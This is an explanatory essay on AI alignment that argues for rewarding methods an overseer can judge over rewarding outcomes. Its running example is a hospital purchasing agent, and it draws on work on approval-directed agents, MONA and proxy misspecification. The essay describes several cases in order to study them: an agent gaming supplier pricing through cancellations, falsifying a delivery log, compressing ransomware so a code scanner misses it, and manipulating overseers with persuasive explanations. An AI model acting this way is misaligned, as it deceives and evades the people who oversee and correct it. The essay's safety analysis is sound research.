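# Rewarding methods an overseer can judge: the argument from the limits of human foresight

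## Rewarding results and rewarding methods

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number, and the people who build the agent decide what earns it. They can reward results, such as winning a game or saving money, or they can reward methods, by having someone score how sensible each proposed action seems before anyone knows how it turns out. Some AI safety researchers favour rewarding methods because people can judge methods they know but cannot foresee the side effects of a strategy that a learning system has found for itself. In their view, rewarding only methods that people can judge is a safeguard in case the goal was specified incompletely.

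The standard advice in the field points the other way, and it too rests on a claim about what people do not know.

### How reward shapes an agent

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the usual account in the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), the field's standard textbook. An agent observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's control, responds with a new state and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. When an action brings low reward, the learning algorithm can change the policy so that the agent picks something else in that state next time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, whereas in supervised learning a person who knows the answers supplies the correct one for every training example.

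Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so training usually aims at the sum of all the rewards still to come, the return. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

where each $R$ is the reward at one step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A chess program normally gets no reward until the game ends. With $\gamma = 1$ it can still learn to give up its queen on move 20, because a win on move 40 counts in full towards the training of move 20. With $\gamma = 0$ only the very next reward counts, and training would give the program no push towards the sacrifice or towards any other move before the last. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards influence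 the training of the present action. A long horizon lets an agent learn plans, including plans that nobody taught it.

### Two ways to pay a purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital has an agent buy its gloves, syringes, infusion tubing and dressings. The head of purchasing decides what earns the agent reward, which makes her the overseer, though a team could also fill this role, with or without AI tools. Rewarding lower spending alone would favour an agent that buys nothing, so she writes that every item the wards request must arrive and that a lower total cost is better. A written or coded statement of which results count as success is an outcome specification. If a month's list would cost $1,000,000 on last year's terms, a program checks the deliveries at the end of the month, adds up the invoices and gives the agent one point for every $1,000 below that amount. Reward computed in this way,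 from the results of the agent's actions, is called outcome reward.

The agent can earn points by familiar methods. Comparing suppliers might save $30,000 and negotiating bulk discounts another $40,000, for a total of 70 points. People have used both methods often enough to have seen their usual effects, including the bad ones. The cheapest gloves may tear, and a bulk order of dressings may expire in the storeroom. But buyers have been making these mistakes for a long time, and a competent one knows to check the gloves and the storeroom before signing.

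With approval, by contrast, the agent shows the overseer each order it proposes before placing it, and she scores the proposal on how good it looks to her. Her score is the reward, and the invoices at the end of the month do not change it. In *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe such a reward as the overseer's estimate of how far an action improves future prospects. They allow many ways of producing the estimate, from a hand-written rule to a prediction market or an entire research project, as long as it does not depend on the actual outcome of the agent's action.

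An overseer who rewards methods still cares about results. The head of purchasing gives a high score to getting quotes from five distributors because she expects it to save money. Outcome reward and approval both aim at a well-stocked hospital that spends less, but outcome reward is based on the invoices and approval on her forecast. The agent can also still explore, since she may give a high score to a method she has never seen if she can follow why it should work.

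In 2022 the research organisation Ought drew much the same distinction, between supervising outcomes and supervising process. One of its examples is an AI adviser on business decisions. A developer could train the adviser on the returns from trades, product launches and hires, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly. Ought also describes a mixture, in which the system imitates human choices and uses a black-box predictor of long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good in advance. Ought expects most real systems to fall somewhere in between, which seems right, but the pure cases are still the place to start because the disagreement is easiest to see there.

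Approval does not by itself shorten the optimization horizon. If an agent is trained to maximize its total approval over a month, it could learn to send the overseer a rosy report in the first week because the report raises the scores she gives in the third. Farquhar and colleagues therefore train each action only on its own immediate reward and approval, so that no action is reinforced by the later reward or approval it leads to.

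### The textbook rule

Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Their immediate reason is that a program can collect rewards for intermediate steps without reaching the goal. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that was also rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take pieces and lose the game. Similarly, a hospital overseer who gives ten points for every bulk discount may end up with a nine-year supply of bandages.

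A broader reason for the rule, and the one that matters most here, is that the designer may not know the best method. In discussing the design of reward signals, Sutton and Barto count it a major advantage of reinforcement learning that a designer can produce a reward without knowing the correct actions. Barto and Thomas Dietterich had already given examples in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004). Few people, if any, can play chess at master level or control a national power grid efficiently and without failures, yet people can score attempts at either. Similarly, the head of purchasing cannot work out the cheapest way to buy four thousand products from sixty distributors, but she can see from the invoices how much was spent. If she had to dictate the method, the agent could do no better than she could.

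How much this reason counts against approval depends on what the overseer has to score. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a finished chess game. Scoring the twentieth move while the game is still open is far harder, and approval requires scores of that kind. But the overseer doesn't have to find the move herself. People often recognise a good idea once someone has explained it, so an agent trained on approval can go beyond what its overseer would have thought of, though not beyond what she can recognise.

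David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton treat that limit as the decisive objection. In the essay excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue against relying on "human prejudgement", where an expert looks at an agent's action and decides whether it is good. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the expert underrates. They want rewards to come from the environment instead.

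The best-known case is Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The move baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game they understood it to be brilliant. An overseer who had to score it before seeing the rest of the game would very likely have marked it down, and an agent trained on such scores would have learned not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues, who defend approval, use the same example and accept that agents trained their way will not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good.

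The textbook does leave a place for what the designer knows, only not in the reward. Many algorithms keep a value function, an estimate of the return the agent can expect from each state. For a simple version of it, Sutton and Barto suggest

$$\hat{v}(s,\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}(s) + v_0(s)$$

Here $v_0(s)$ is the designer's initial guess about the state $s$. The other term combines features of the state, $\mathbf{x}(s)$, with weights $\mathbf{w}$ that start at zero and change with experience. The head of purchasing could build her belief in bulk discounts into $v_0$. The agent would begin by favouring them, but if the invoices showed that they didn't save money, the learned term would come to outweigh her guess. Rewarding approval removes that correction, because a proposal she scores low keeps its low score however much money it would have saved.

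Sutton and Barto allow exceptions to their rule. When reward is so rare that an agent never finds it, they recommend shaping, a technique from animal training in which the trainer starts with an easier reward and gradually moves it towards the real one. They also report experiments in which an agent came closer to its designer's goal by pursuing a different one. They give taste as an example from nature. Animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, but evolution has given them a liking for certain flavours that mostly serves the same purpose. All these exceptions deal with limits in the learner's time, information or computing power. The case for approval starts from limits in the overseer, which the rule does not address.

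### A saving nobody can explain

After the hospital agent has trained on outcome reward for a long time, spending drops by $120,000 in one month, for a reward well beyond the 70 points that the familiar methods can earn. The agent has found a pattern of small orders, cancellations and repeat orders that makes the distributors' pricing software quote less. No buyer has ever ordered this way, and nobody in the department can explain why it works. This is a novel strategy, a course of action found by optimization that people have not used and may not understand.

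Now suppose that the distributors' software also rates customers for reliability, and that each cancellation lowers the hospital's rating. For a year this makes no difference, and the agent receives its highest rewards ever. Then a factory closes, infusion tubing runs short, and the distributors fill the orders of their better-rated customers first. The hospital's place in that queue is an omitted effect, meaning a consequence the overseer cares about but that is missing from the outcome specification. She left it out because it had never occurred to her that a way of ordering could change it.

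Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The purchasing agent does this, although it need not have any notion of deceiving anyone. Training strengthened whatever behavior preceded a low bill, including the cancellations. Sutton and Barto warn that agents can discover unexpected ways of obtaining reward, some of them undesirable or even dangerous, and call this a longstanding challenge for any method based on optimization.

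The definition is hard to apply because of the condition "if they understood it". If the distributors had kept no reliability ratings, the same cancellations would have been clever buying, and the invoices would have looked the same. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about Move 37, whose success proved its quality because the rules of Go define winning perfectly. Where the reward may be wrong, an incomprehensible strategy can succeed because people had missed a good idea, or because it has led into unfamiliar conditions where the reward no longer tracks what the designer wanted. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can reliably notice such a situation, let alone decide which of the two it is.

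Once the overseer knows about the ratings, the natural response is to repair the specification by subtracting points for cancelled orders, much as she ruled out buying nothing at the start. Farquhar and colleagues call this patching, and it depends on someone noticing the harm, as happened in the hospital when the tubing ran out.

One reason for rewarding methods, separate from the argument about foresight, is that results can be hard to measure. Ought points out that for a task such as predicting a vaccine's effects over decades, outcome data is expensive or impossible to gather, so the supervisor has little to go on except the quality of the reasoning. The hospital, however, receives accurate invoices every month, and its head of purchasing really does want a lower bill. If the overseer can measure that part of a good result so easily, why reward anything else?

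## The argument and its premises

Accurate invoices were no help against the tubing shortage, because they measure only what the head of purchasing thought to ask for. The case for rewarding methods generalises from troubles of this kind. It has six premises:

1. The outcome specification omits some consequences that the overseer cares about.
2. Optimizing for outcome reward tends to find novel strategies.
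3. The overseer judges familiar methods reliably, including their omitted effects.
4. The overseer cannot foresee the omitted effects of novel strategies.
5. The overseer can tell whether they are looking at a method they can judge or one they cannot.
6. The expected harm from novel strategies exceeds the expected gain from them.

The conclusion is that the overseer should reward only evaluable methods. A method is evaluable if the overseer can judge its effects, including the omitted ones, before anyone uses it.

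Premises 1 and 3 are compatible mainly because it is much easier to recognise a problem in a particular proposal than to list every possible problem in advance. The head of purchasing knows that cheap gloves tear, but she left glove quality out of the specification, which was a short rule about deliveries and cost. Approval lets her judge each proposed order using her years of purchasing experience, including knowledge she never wrote down. If the agent used only familiar methods, she could manage without approval. Some gloves would tear, she would add a line about quality, and after a few years the specification would cover most of the usual mistakes. But a novel strategy can have an effect that nobody has listed.

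The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. In Go, for example, the rules cover everything the players are trying to achieve, so the reward omits nothing. If the purchasing agent never got beyond quotes and bulk discounts, outcome reward would teach it much the same habits as approval, and more accurately, because it would rely on invoices rather than the overseer's guesses. If she misjudged gloves and dressings as badly as she misjudges cancellations, her scores would be no safer than rewards based on invoices. If she could foresee the queue for tubing, she could subtract points for losing a place in it. If she often believed she understood a proposal when she did not, she would approve harmful schemes along with good ones. And if surprises did more good than harm on average, the hospital should put up with an occasional shortage.

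The premises are about whether people have used a method, while the conclusion is about whether the overseer can judge it, and an overseer can sometimes judge a new method. Suppose the agent proposes that three neighbouring hospitals pool their glove orders and share a warehouse. Nobody in the department has done this before, but the head of purchasing can understand why it would save money, and she can ask what happens if the warehouse floods. Premise 4 is therefore too strong. The argument needs only the narrower claim that some novel strategies have consequences the overseer can't foresee and that optimization tends to find those strategies. This claim also makes the conclusion easier to accept, because the hospital can still share the warehouse.

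### What the overseer has to be able to do

An overseer might have three abilities that are easy to confuse. The first is judging familiar methods, as the head of purchasing does when she checks the gloves before signing. The second is spotting the harm in novel methods. For the cancellation scheme, the overseer would have to work out from a list of small orders that the distributors rate their customers, that cancelling lowers the rating, and that the rating will matter when a factory closes. The third is noticing that she does not understand a method, which here means realising that she cannot say why cancelling an order should make the next one cheaper.

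The argument requires the overseer to judge familiar methods and notice when she does not understand. She does not have to spot harm in novel strategies, which she cannot do according to premise 4. She can still prevent a harm she cannot see, because approval changes what happens by default. Under outcome reward, a strategy that lowers the bill keeps its reward unless somebody finds something wrong with it. Under approval, a proposal earns a high score only if the overseer sees why it should help. The cancellations would score badly because, as with any other apparently pointless order, she would not see why they should help.

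David Lindner, who worked on *MONA*, made this point in an interview with Filan (2025) on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He expects that when an agent schemes to exploit its reward, the early steps will look very weird to people. An overseer who does not detect the scheme would still wonder why she should favour such a step. If she scores it below some ordinary alternative, training does not push the agent towards it.

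Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by operating a computer and discovers that it can send phishing emails carrying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The developers scan all outgoing code and would catch this. But if they penalise the agent whenever the scanner catches it, and otherwise go on rewarding profit, it may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who scores each step in advance has no reason to rate compressed code above uncompressed code, even if she has never thought of compression as a danger, so training does not push the agent towards compressing it.

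This makes the argument stronger than the claim that the overseer will catch bad behaviour. Catching it means spotting harm in novel strategies, which will get harder as agents become more capable. If the overseer misses the harm in the cancellations, the hospital loses its place in the queue, but if the overseer merely fails to see the point of them, it loses only a discount. Google DeepMind (2025) sets a similar requirement for the monitors that check what AI systems do. A monitor must detect when it is unsure whether an action is safe, and then reject the action or flag it for review.

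Premise 5 can take a modest form, in which the overseer does not have to raise an alarm about methods she can't follow, as long as she does not give them extra credit. Otherwise the premise might seem to conflict with Farquhar and colleagues' doubt that people can reliably tell when an agent's success has carried it into conditions where the reward no longer means much. That doubt applies to an overseer reviewing the purchasing agent's best month ever, who sees a $120,000 saving and needs a reason to object. When she scores the first cancellation, she has no saving to look at, so she needs a reason to be pleased with it.

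Even the modest form can fail when the overseer understands only part of a plan. Filan pointed out in the same interview that an overseer will give a bad plan a low score if they foresee none of it or all of it. The danger is an overseer who correctly predicts a good result but does not see the bad way the plan achieves it. One of his examples is an AI that sets up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company. In the hospital, the agent might propose hiring an outside ordering service that keeps a tenth of whatever it saves. The head of purchasing can predict with some confidence that the service will save money, since its fee depends on the savings, but she has no idea how, and the service may well do it by cancelling orders.

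Lindner agreed that this case is a real problem, because the overseer is in effect approving anything that scores well on the outcome. He thought it less likely than the overseer seeing nothing or seeing everything, and had trouble coming up with good stories in which someone predicts the future very well but misses that the path is bad. Filan's example seems to be such a story, and people often hire contractors on this basis. Premise 5 should at least require the overseer to notice when she does not understand how a plan will work, even if she is quite sure that it will.

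### Christiano's approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. He called such agents approval-directed and contrasted them with goal-directed agents, which choose whatever actions they expect to bring about a desired outcome.

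An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the action looks good to the agent and the agent predicts that it would look good to the overseer. Christiano concluded that the less capable of the two limits how good the agent's decisions can be. A purchasing agent that knows little about suppliers will not come up with good proposals, and one that knows far more than the head of purchasing will still choose only what she would rate highly. He accepted that this is sometimes a loss, as in chess, where an agent should make good moves whether or not its overseer would think them good. But in most situations he expected approval to bring the benefits of pursuing a goal while being easier to define and more robust to mistakes.

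The same limit makes approval-direction robust or, as Christiano put it, makes it fail gracefully. He expected that if the overseer was bored and barely looked at the proposals, the agent would become a careless worker, which somebody would soon notice. If the agent is cleverer than the overseer realised, some of its cleverness goes unused. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is a worse problem, because it has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who would correct it.

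How gracefully it fails depends on how the overseer assigns scores, as another of his examples shows. An agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance the bridge will collapse, and it believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected score of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If instead driving onto a collapsing bridge scores −100 and a needless detour scores 0.9, crossing has an expected score of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and the detour about 0.90, so the agent takes the detour. Unless the scores reflect the size of a possible harm, the agent will treat a disaster like any other second-best choice.

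Christiano's proposal relies most heavily on premise 4. If the overseer cannot see the value of an action, the agent will not take it, so the overseer's limited foresight limits what the agent does. The proposal also needs the overseer's considered judgement to be good, as in premise 3. It uses premise 2 as a possibility, that the agent may be more capable than the overseer, because otherwise the limit would neither sacrifice any benefit nor protect anyone. Christiano also described how premise 5 can fail. An overseer may rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find that action. His suggested remedy was to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, so that it would look for good proposals only in ways the overseer would approve of, which would not include searching the overseer's ratings for mistakes.

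In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped these agents with others that serve their users' short-term preferences, and called them all act-based. He wrote that they have only as much foresight as their users, and that in some sense this is why they are robust. If people can't understand how an action helps them, the agent doesn't take it. This requires users to be wise themselves, roughly the intellectual peers of the systems they use. He thought this less demanding than it sounds, because a person can spend days evaluating a decision that the AI made in seconds, use other AI systems to help, and delegate the evaluation to people they trust.

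Two objections appear in the comments there. Christiano reports one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. An agent has to learn a model of what its user approves of, and it might generalise wrongly, for instance to "whatever maximizes utility" under a mistaken notion of utility, and then do something irreversible such as killing the user. Christiano replied that anyone can see this is a comically bad prediction of what the user would approve of, though he allowed that it may look so obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans. Ryan Carey's objection seems harder to answer. He granted that actions near good ones may be good too, as long as the agent draws its actions from the range of things people normally do, but argued that an agent that searches all possible actions for the highest score could still land on something strange that nobody foresaw. The novel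 strategy would then have come in through the approval score itself, which is the failure that premise 5 rules out.

### A goal that nobody can specify

In the 2022 Ought essay, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun put more weight on premise 1. Writing an outcome specification more carefully can prevent some omissions, but they argue that care is not enough. Their example of a goal that nobody can specify is "don't cause side-effects we wouldn't like if we understood them".

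The head of purchasing can forbid torn gloves, late deliveries and, once the tubing has run out, cancelled orders. To forbid every effect she would dislike if she understood it, she would need a program that recognises effects she does not yet understand. She could try forbidding all side effects, but every order affects suppliers, prices and storerooms, and most of these effects are harmless. Premises 1 and 4 therefore have a common source, because the specification is incomplete exactly where the overseer cannot foresee the effects. Someone who accepts one premise should find the other more likely.

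Developers cannot write the goal down, so they use stand-ins for it, and Stuhlmüller and Byun say that these do not fully distinguish things that seem good from things that are good. As learning systems improve, more effort goes into raising the measured score. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is an easier way to raise it, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that this will eventually happen. This is a strong form of premise 2, because it implies that optimization not only reaches unfamiliar situations but moves toward those where the measure is easiest to satisfy, and the measure may be wrong there.

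The other half of the argument draws on cases in which people trust a result because they understand the steps. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it was made of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan. Programmers trust an algorithm after reasoning through what each line does. Archaeologists can't go back and check when the first stone tools were made, so they date the tools by the surrounding layer of sediment, and date the layer by iron-bearing minerals that preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field at the time. These examples support a stronger claim than premise 3. The telescope as a whole was new, and people could judge it because they could judge its parts and how the parts fitted together. That is the best reason to think that people can evaluate methods well beyond the familiar ones.

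A reader commenting on the forum version of *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* doubted that this holds as systems grow. He thought that if he knew what a learning system had been optimized for, and in what environment, he could predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program that people had written in thousands of lines. He suggested spending limited human attention on specifying the outcome better. This is a fair point about very complicated processes, but it does not refute the argument. Knowing that the purchasing agent was optimized for low invoices lets the hospital predict low invoices, but not the problem with the tubing. The objection does expose a weakness in judging step by step, because steps can each look reasonable, as cancelling an order sometimes does, and still combine into something nobody would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge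 this in their post about *MONA*, warning that the path to a disastrous exploit might also be the one that seems best to people at every step.

Stuhlmüller and Byun do not argue for premise 6 in general. They concede that a developer can almost always do better on any one measure by optimizing the whole system for it. They count on people to give up that advantage for the most important, high-stakes uses if early advanced AI systems cause trouble.

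### Keeping the agent in the light

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight at night. People know how to evaluate what an agent does inside the spotlight, but can only guess whether its actions outside it are good. AlphaGo is their evidence for premise 2, because it showed that reinforcement learning does not keep an agent inside the spotlight. Much research on overseeing AI aims to widen the spotlight, for instance by giving people AI tools that help them check an agent's work. Farquhar and colleagues instead train the agent in a way that gives it no incentive to step outside. Their method, which combines approval with a short optimization horizon, worked as intended in their small test environments.

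They state the restriction on the overseer's knowledge more precisely than the earlier writers. In the strictest version, the overseer imagines completing the task herself and approves an action only if it would help her do so. They consider this too conservative because it limits the agent to plans she could carry out alone. In the version they expect to be right in many cases, she predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. The agent can then earn approval for things she could not have done, but only to the extent that she can see why they help. For example, it might work faster and at a larger scale than any person could, or find a new strategy and explain it to her.

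Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain itself makes it more likely to get approval by bad means within a single step. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), a discussion of the same basic approach, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects training to produce proposals that look better than they are. He expects the explanations to grow more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, or even disinformation where the people checking them can't verify the facts. He thinks this is much less bad than an AI manipulating people into helping it escape. It is still a serious problem for premise 5, because the head of purchasing admits new methods when the agent's explanations convince her, and training rewards the agent for being convincing.

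Which actions an overseer can judge in advance also depends on who the overseer is and how long they look, so premise 4 is a claim about a particular overseer with a particular amount of time. Farquhar and colleagues treat AlphaGo's Move 37 as well beyond what a human overseer could have judged. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, is less sure. When Lee Sedol saw the move, he thought hard about it rather than dismissing it as a blunder, and commentators seemed partly to follow it. Filan guesses that a top professional of the time might have scored it well, while a strong amateur would not. For some of the opening moves that AI later introduced, he says, people can see the point once they look about ten moves ahead.

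Of the three statements, Farquhar and colleagues' comes closest to arguing for premise 6. They say that whether it is worth sacrificing strategies like Move 37 depends on how much there is to gain and lose from novelty and on how likely the agent is to learn each kind of strategy. In January 2025 they judged the dangers of current systems too limited to justify the sacrifice, and recommended their method only as preparation for systems with strongly superhuman abilities. Byrnes thinks the sacrifice could be far greater than they suggest. He expects that by the time safety really matters, an AI confined in this way may be unable to do anything significant. He bases this on his view that advanced AI will work more like learning in the brain than like today's language models, and says that it may not apply to those models. Lindner is more optimistic because he finds research proposals much easier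 to evaluate than to invent, and often recognises a student's idea as excellent though he would never have thought of it.

Both sides are guessing. Filan suggested an experiment to measure the loss in one domain by training a Go program on the approval of a simulated 5-dan amateur, who is well below professional strength, and seeing how much stronger than the amateur it becomes. Lindner thought this was a great idea. But because the rules of Go are completely specified, the experiment would measure only the loss from strategies the restriction rules out. Measuring the harm it prevents would require a domain where the specification is incomplete.

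## What an outcome specification leaves out

Few tasks are as completely specified as Go. Economists and lawyers have long studied the gaps in contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply that research to rewards in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, comparing a reward function to a contract with a worker. The ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

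Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for most of them. Contract writers fail to think of some circumstances, and they leave out others because working them out would take more effort than it seems worth or because no court could check them. The hospital's specification has gaps of all these kinds. The head of purchasing never imagined that cancellations could move the hospital down a queue. She may well have thought about how gloves feel after a ten-hour shift and decided that surveying the wards every month was too much trouble. She certainly wants distributors to trust the hospital, but has no idea how a program would measure trust. More careful drafting would add the feel of the gloves to the specification, but not the effect of cancellations on the hospital's place in the queue.

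Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This supports premise 1, but it doesn't show that the omissions do much harm. People sign incomplete contracts every day, and most of these contracts work well enough. Some people leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and renegotiate.

Incomplete contracts work partly because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work by Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If its reward mentions only boxes, it will ignore the vase. A human mover whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because otherwise she might have to pay for it, lose her next job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that AI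 systems will need some way to consult the same outside norms. They don't think anyone could list the norms, because the right action depends on the situation, and the vase wouldn't matter if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients.

An agent with this kind of common sense would weaken the case for approval, because the head of purchasing could leave as much unsaid as she does with a human buyer. Language models can already explain why a mover should avoid a vase, but tests that several groups ran in 2026 suggest they may not act on such knowledge when a shortcut would raise their score.

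### Omission, wrong weight and altered measurement

The specification left out the hospital's lost place in the queue, but a specification can also include an effect and give it the wrong weight. Suppose the head of purchasing responds to the shortage by deducting one point for every late delivery. Since the agent earns one point for each $1,000 it saves, this treats a late delivery as a $1,000 loss. If a late delivery costs the hospital about $5,000 in postponed treatments and staff time, an agent that causes twenty of them to save $30,000 gains 10 points while the hospital loses about $70,000.

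A specification can also list the right effects at the right weights and still produce a wrong score if the agent can alter the measurement. The program that checks deliveries reads a log in which storeroom staff record what has arrived. If the agent can write to the log, it can record a late box as on time.

These faults need different fixes. Someone has to think of an omitted effect before it can be added to the list, whereas a wrong weight can often be corrected by finding out how much a listed effect matters. The problem with the delivery log can mostly be fixed by locking the log. The argument from limited foresight therefore applies most directly to omissions, although whoever locks the log still has to foresee that an agent would use it in this way.

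Even a small mistake in a reward weight can do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay in an intermediate state or go on to the real goal. The goal has a large reward, $M$, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long spell in an ordinary state afterwards. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of $M/20$, which the agent can collect at every step by staying there. If a trip to the goal, including the long spell, takes a hundred steps, the goal earns only about $M/100$ per step, so the agent stays where it is. Similarly, a purchasing agent with a small bonus for each day of active negotiation might negotiate all year and sign nothing.

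### How harder search spends what nobody counts

In its first months, the hospital agent might save money without harming anyone by comparing suppliers and removing duplicate orders. After that, further savings have to come from changes such as buying thinner gloves, taking up more of the storeroom staff's time or trying the distributors' patience. The specification mentions none of these effects, so the agent earns the same reward for a saving whether or not it causes them. The same omission can therefore do more harm as the agent optimizes further.

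In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when this must happen. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes and is better off with more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy for the real goal that includes only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so the robot can't increase everything forever. Formally, a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute.

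Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the overall utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. For illustration, let the ranking start with 1 each for these and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and let nothing fall below zero. As the system optimizes the proxy, it moves down this table:

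| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the overall utility rise together, because giving up a little diversity raises revenue a lot. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising but the overall utility falls. The last step raises the proxy score by 1% and cuts the overall utility by about 12%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern for every pair of attributes the designers might choose as the proxy.

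Their first theorem states that if the optimization reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase its score, so the state would not be final. They point out that minimizing the missing attributes might still be the right thing to do if lower bills never lost value compared with the attributes sacrificed for them.

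Two further conditions must hold for the person to end up badly off. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. More exactly, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that utility must be compact (closed and bounded). Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall a long way. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimization eventually pushes utility below it if the missing attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for any fixed proxy and any optimization method that gets as close as possible to the highest proxy score.

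Diminishing returns are one way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

where $U$ is the person's utility. This is roughly how much utility the person gains for each unit of the shared resource that goes into the attribute. It is enough if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource per unit. Most things people want seem to have diminishing returns. A hospital that already pays very little for gloves gains little from paying less still.

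The minimum matters just as much in practice. If the worst a distributor does to a badly rated customer is deliver a day late, the hospital can lose at most a day. If the distributor can leave the customer without infusion tubing for a month, the omission is far more dangerous, even though the specification and the invoices are the same. The theorem also describes optimization carried to its limit. An agent that stopped at the second row of the table would have left its designers better off, but the proxy score gives no indication that it should stop there.

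Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave the missing attributes as they were, so that each gain in the proxy is a real gain. The second is for the person to regularly replace the proxy with one that includes whatever matters most at that moment. This brings steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The result is more encouraging than the hospital's experience with patching, though it assumes that the person sees the entire state of the world at every check. Regular updates help with omissions that show up quickly, but the head of purchasing could not see the hospital's reliability rating.

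Limiting an agent to methods its overseer can evaluate is similar to having it leave alone the attributes missing from the outcome specification, because the agent can then take only actions whose effects on those attributes are reasonably well known.

A milder version of the result holds when the agent divides up effort instead of resources. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that an agent spreads limited effort over several qualities of its work and that the evaluation covers only some of them. If the evaluation misses a quality that is really worth $w_i$, the agent behaves as if it were worth $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Here $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the agent's behavior. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent gives an uncovered quality half the weight it should,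 so it neglects that quality without abandoning it.

The axioms build in much of this conclusion. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved the central point for human workers in 1991. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell Holmström and Milgrom's example of a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. The school will get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. This suggests that the hospital could instead keep the outcome reward but weaken it, so that the agent has less to gain from the last few savings.

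### When harder search does no extra damage

Some omitted effects are unrelated to what the agent is optimizing. Suppose the head of purchasing forgot that nurses like glove boxes that open easily, and suppose how easily a box opens is unrelated to its price. An agent will then get an average box whether it takes the cheapest of ten offers or the cheapest of ten thousand. The omission leaves the nurses worse off, but searching harder doesn't add to the harm. If glove makers save money by using less material, however, the cheapest of ten thousand offers will probably be for thinner gloves than the cheapest of ten.

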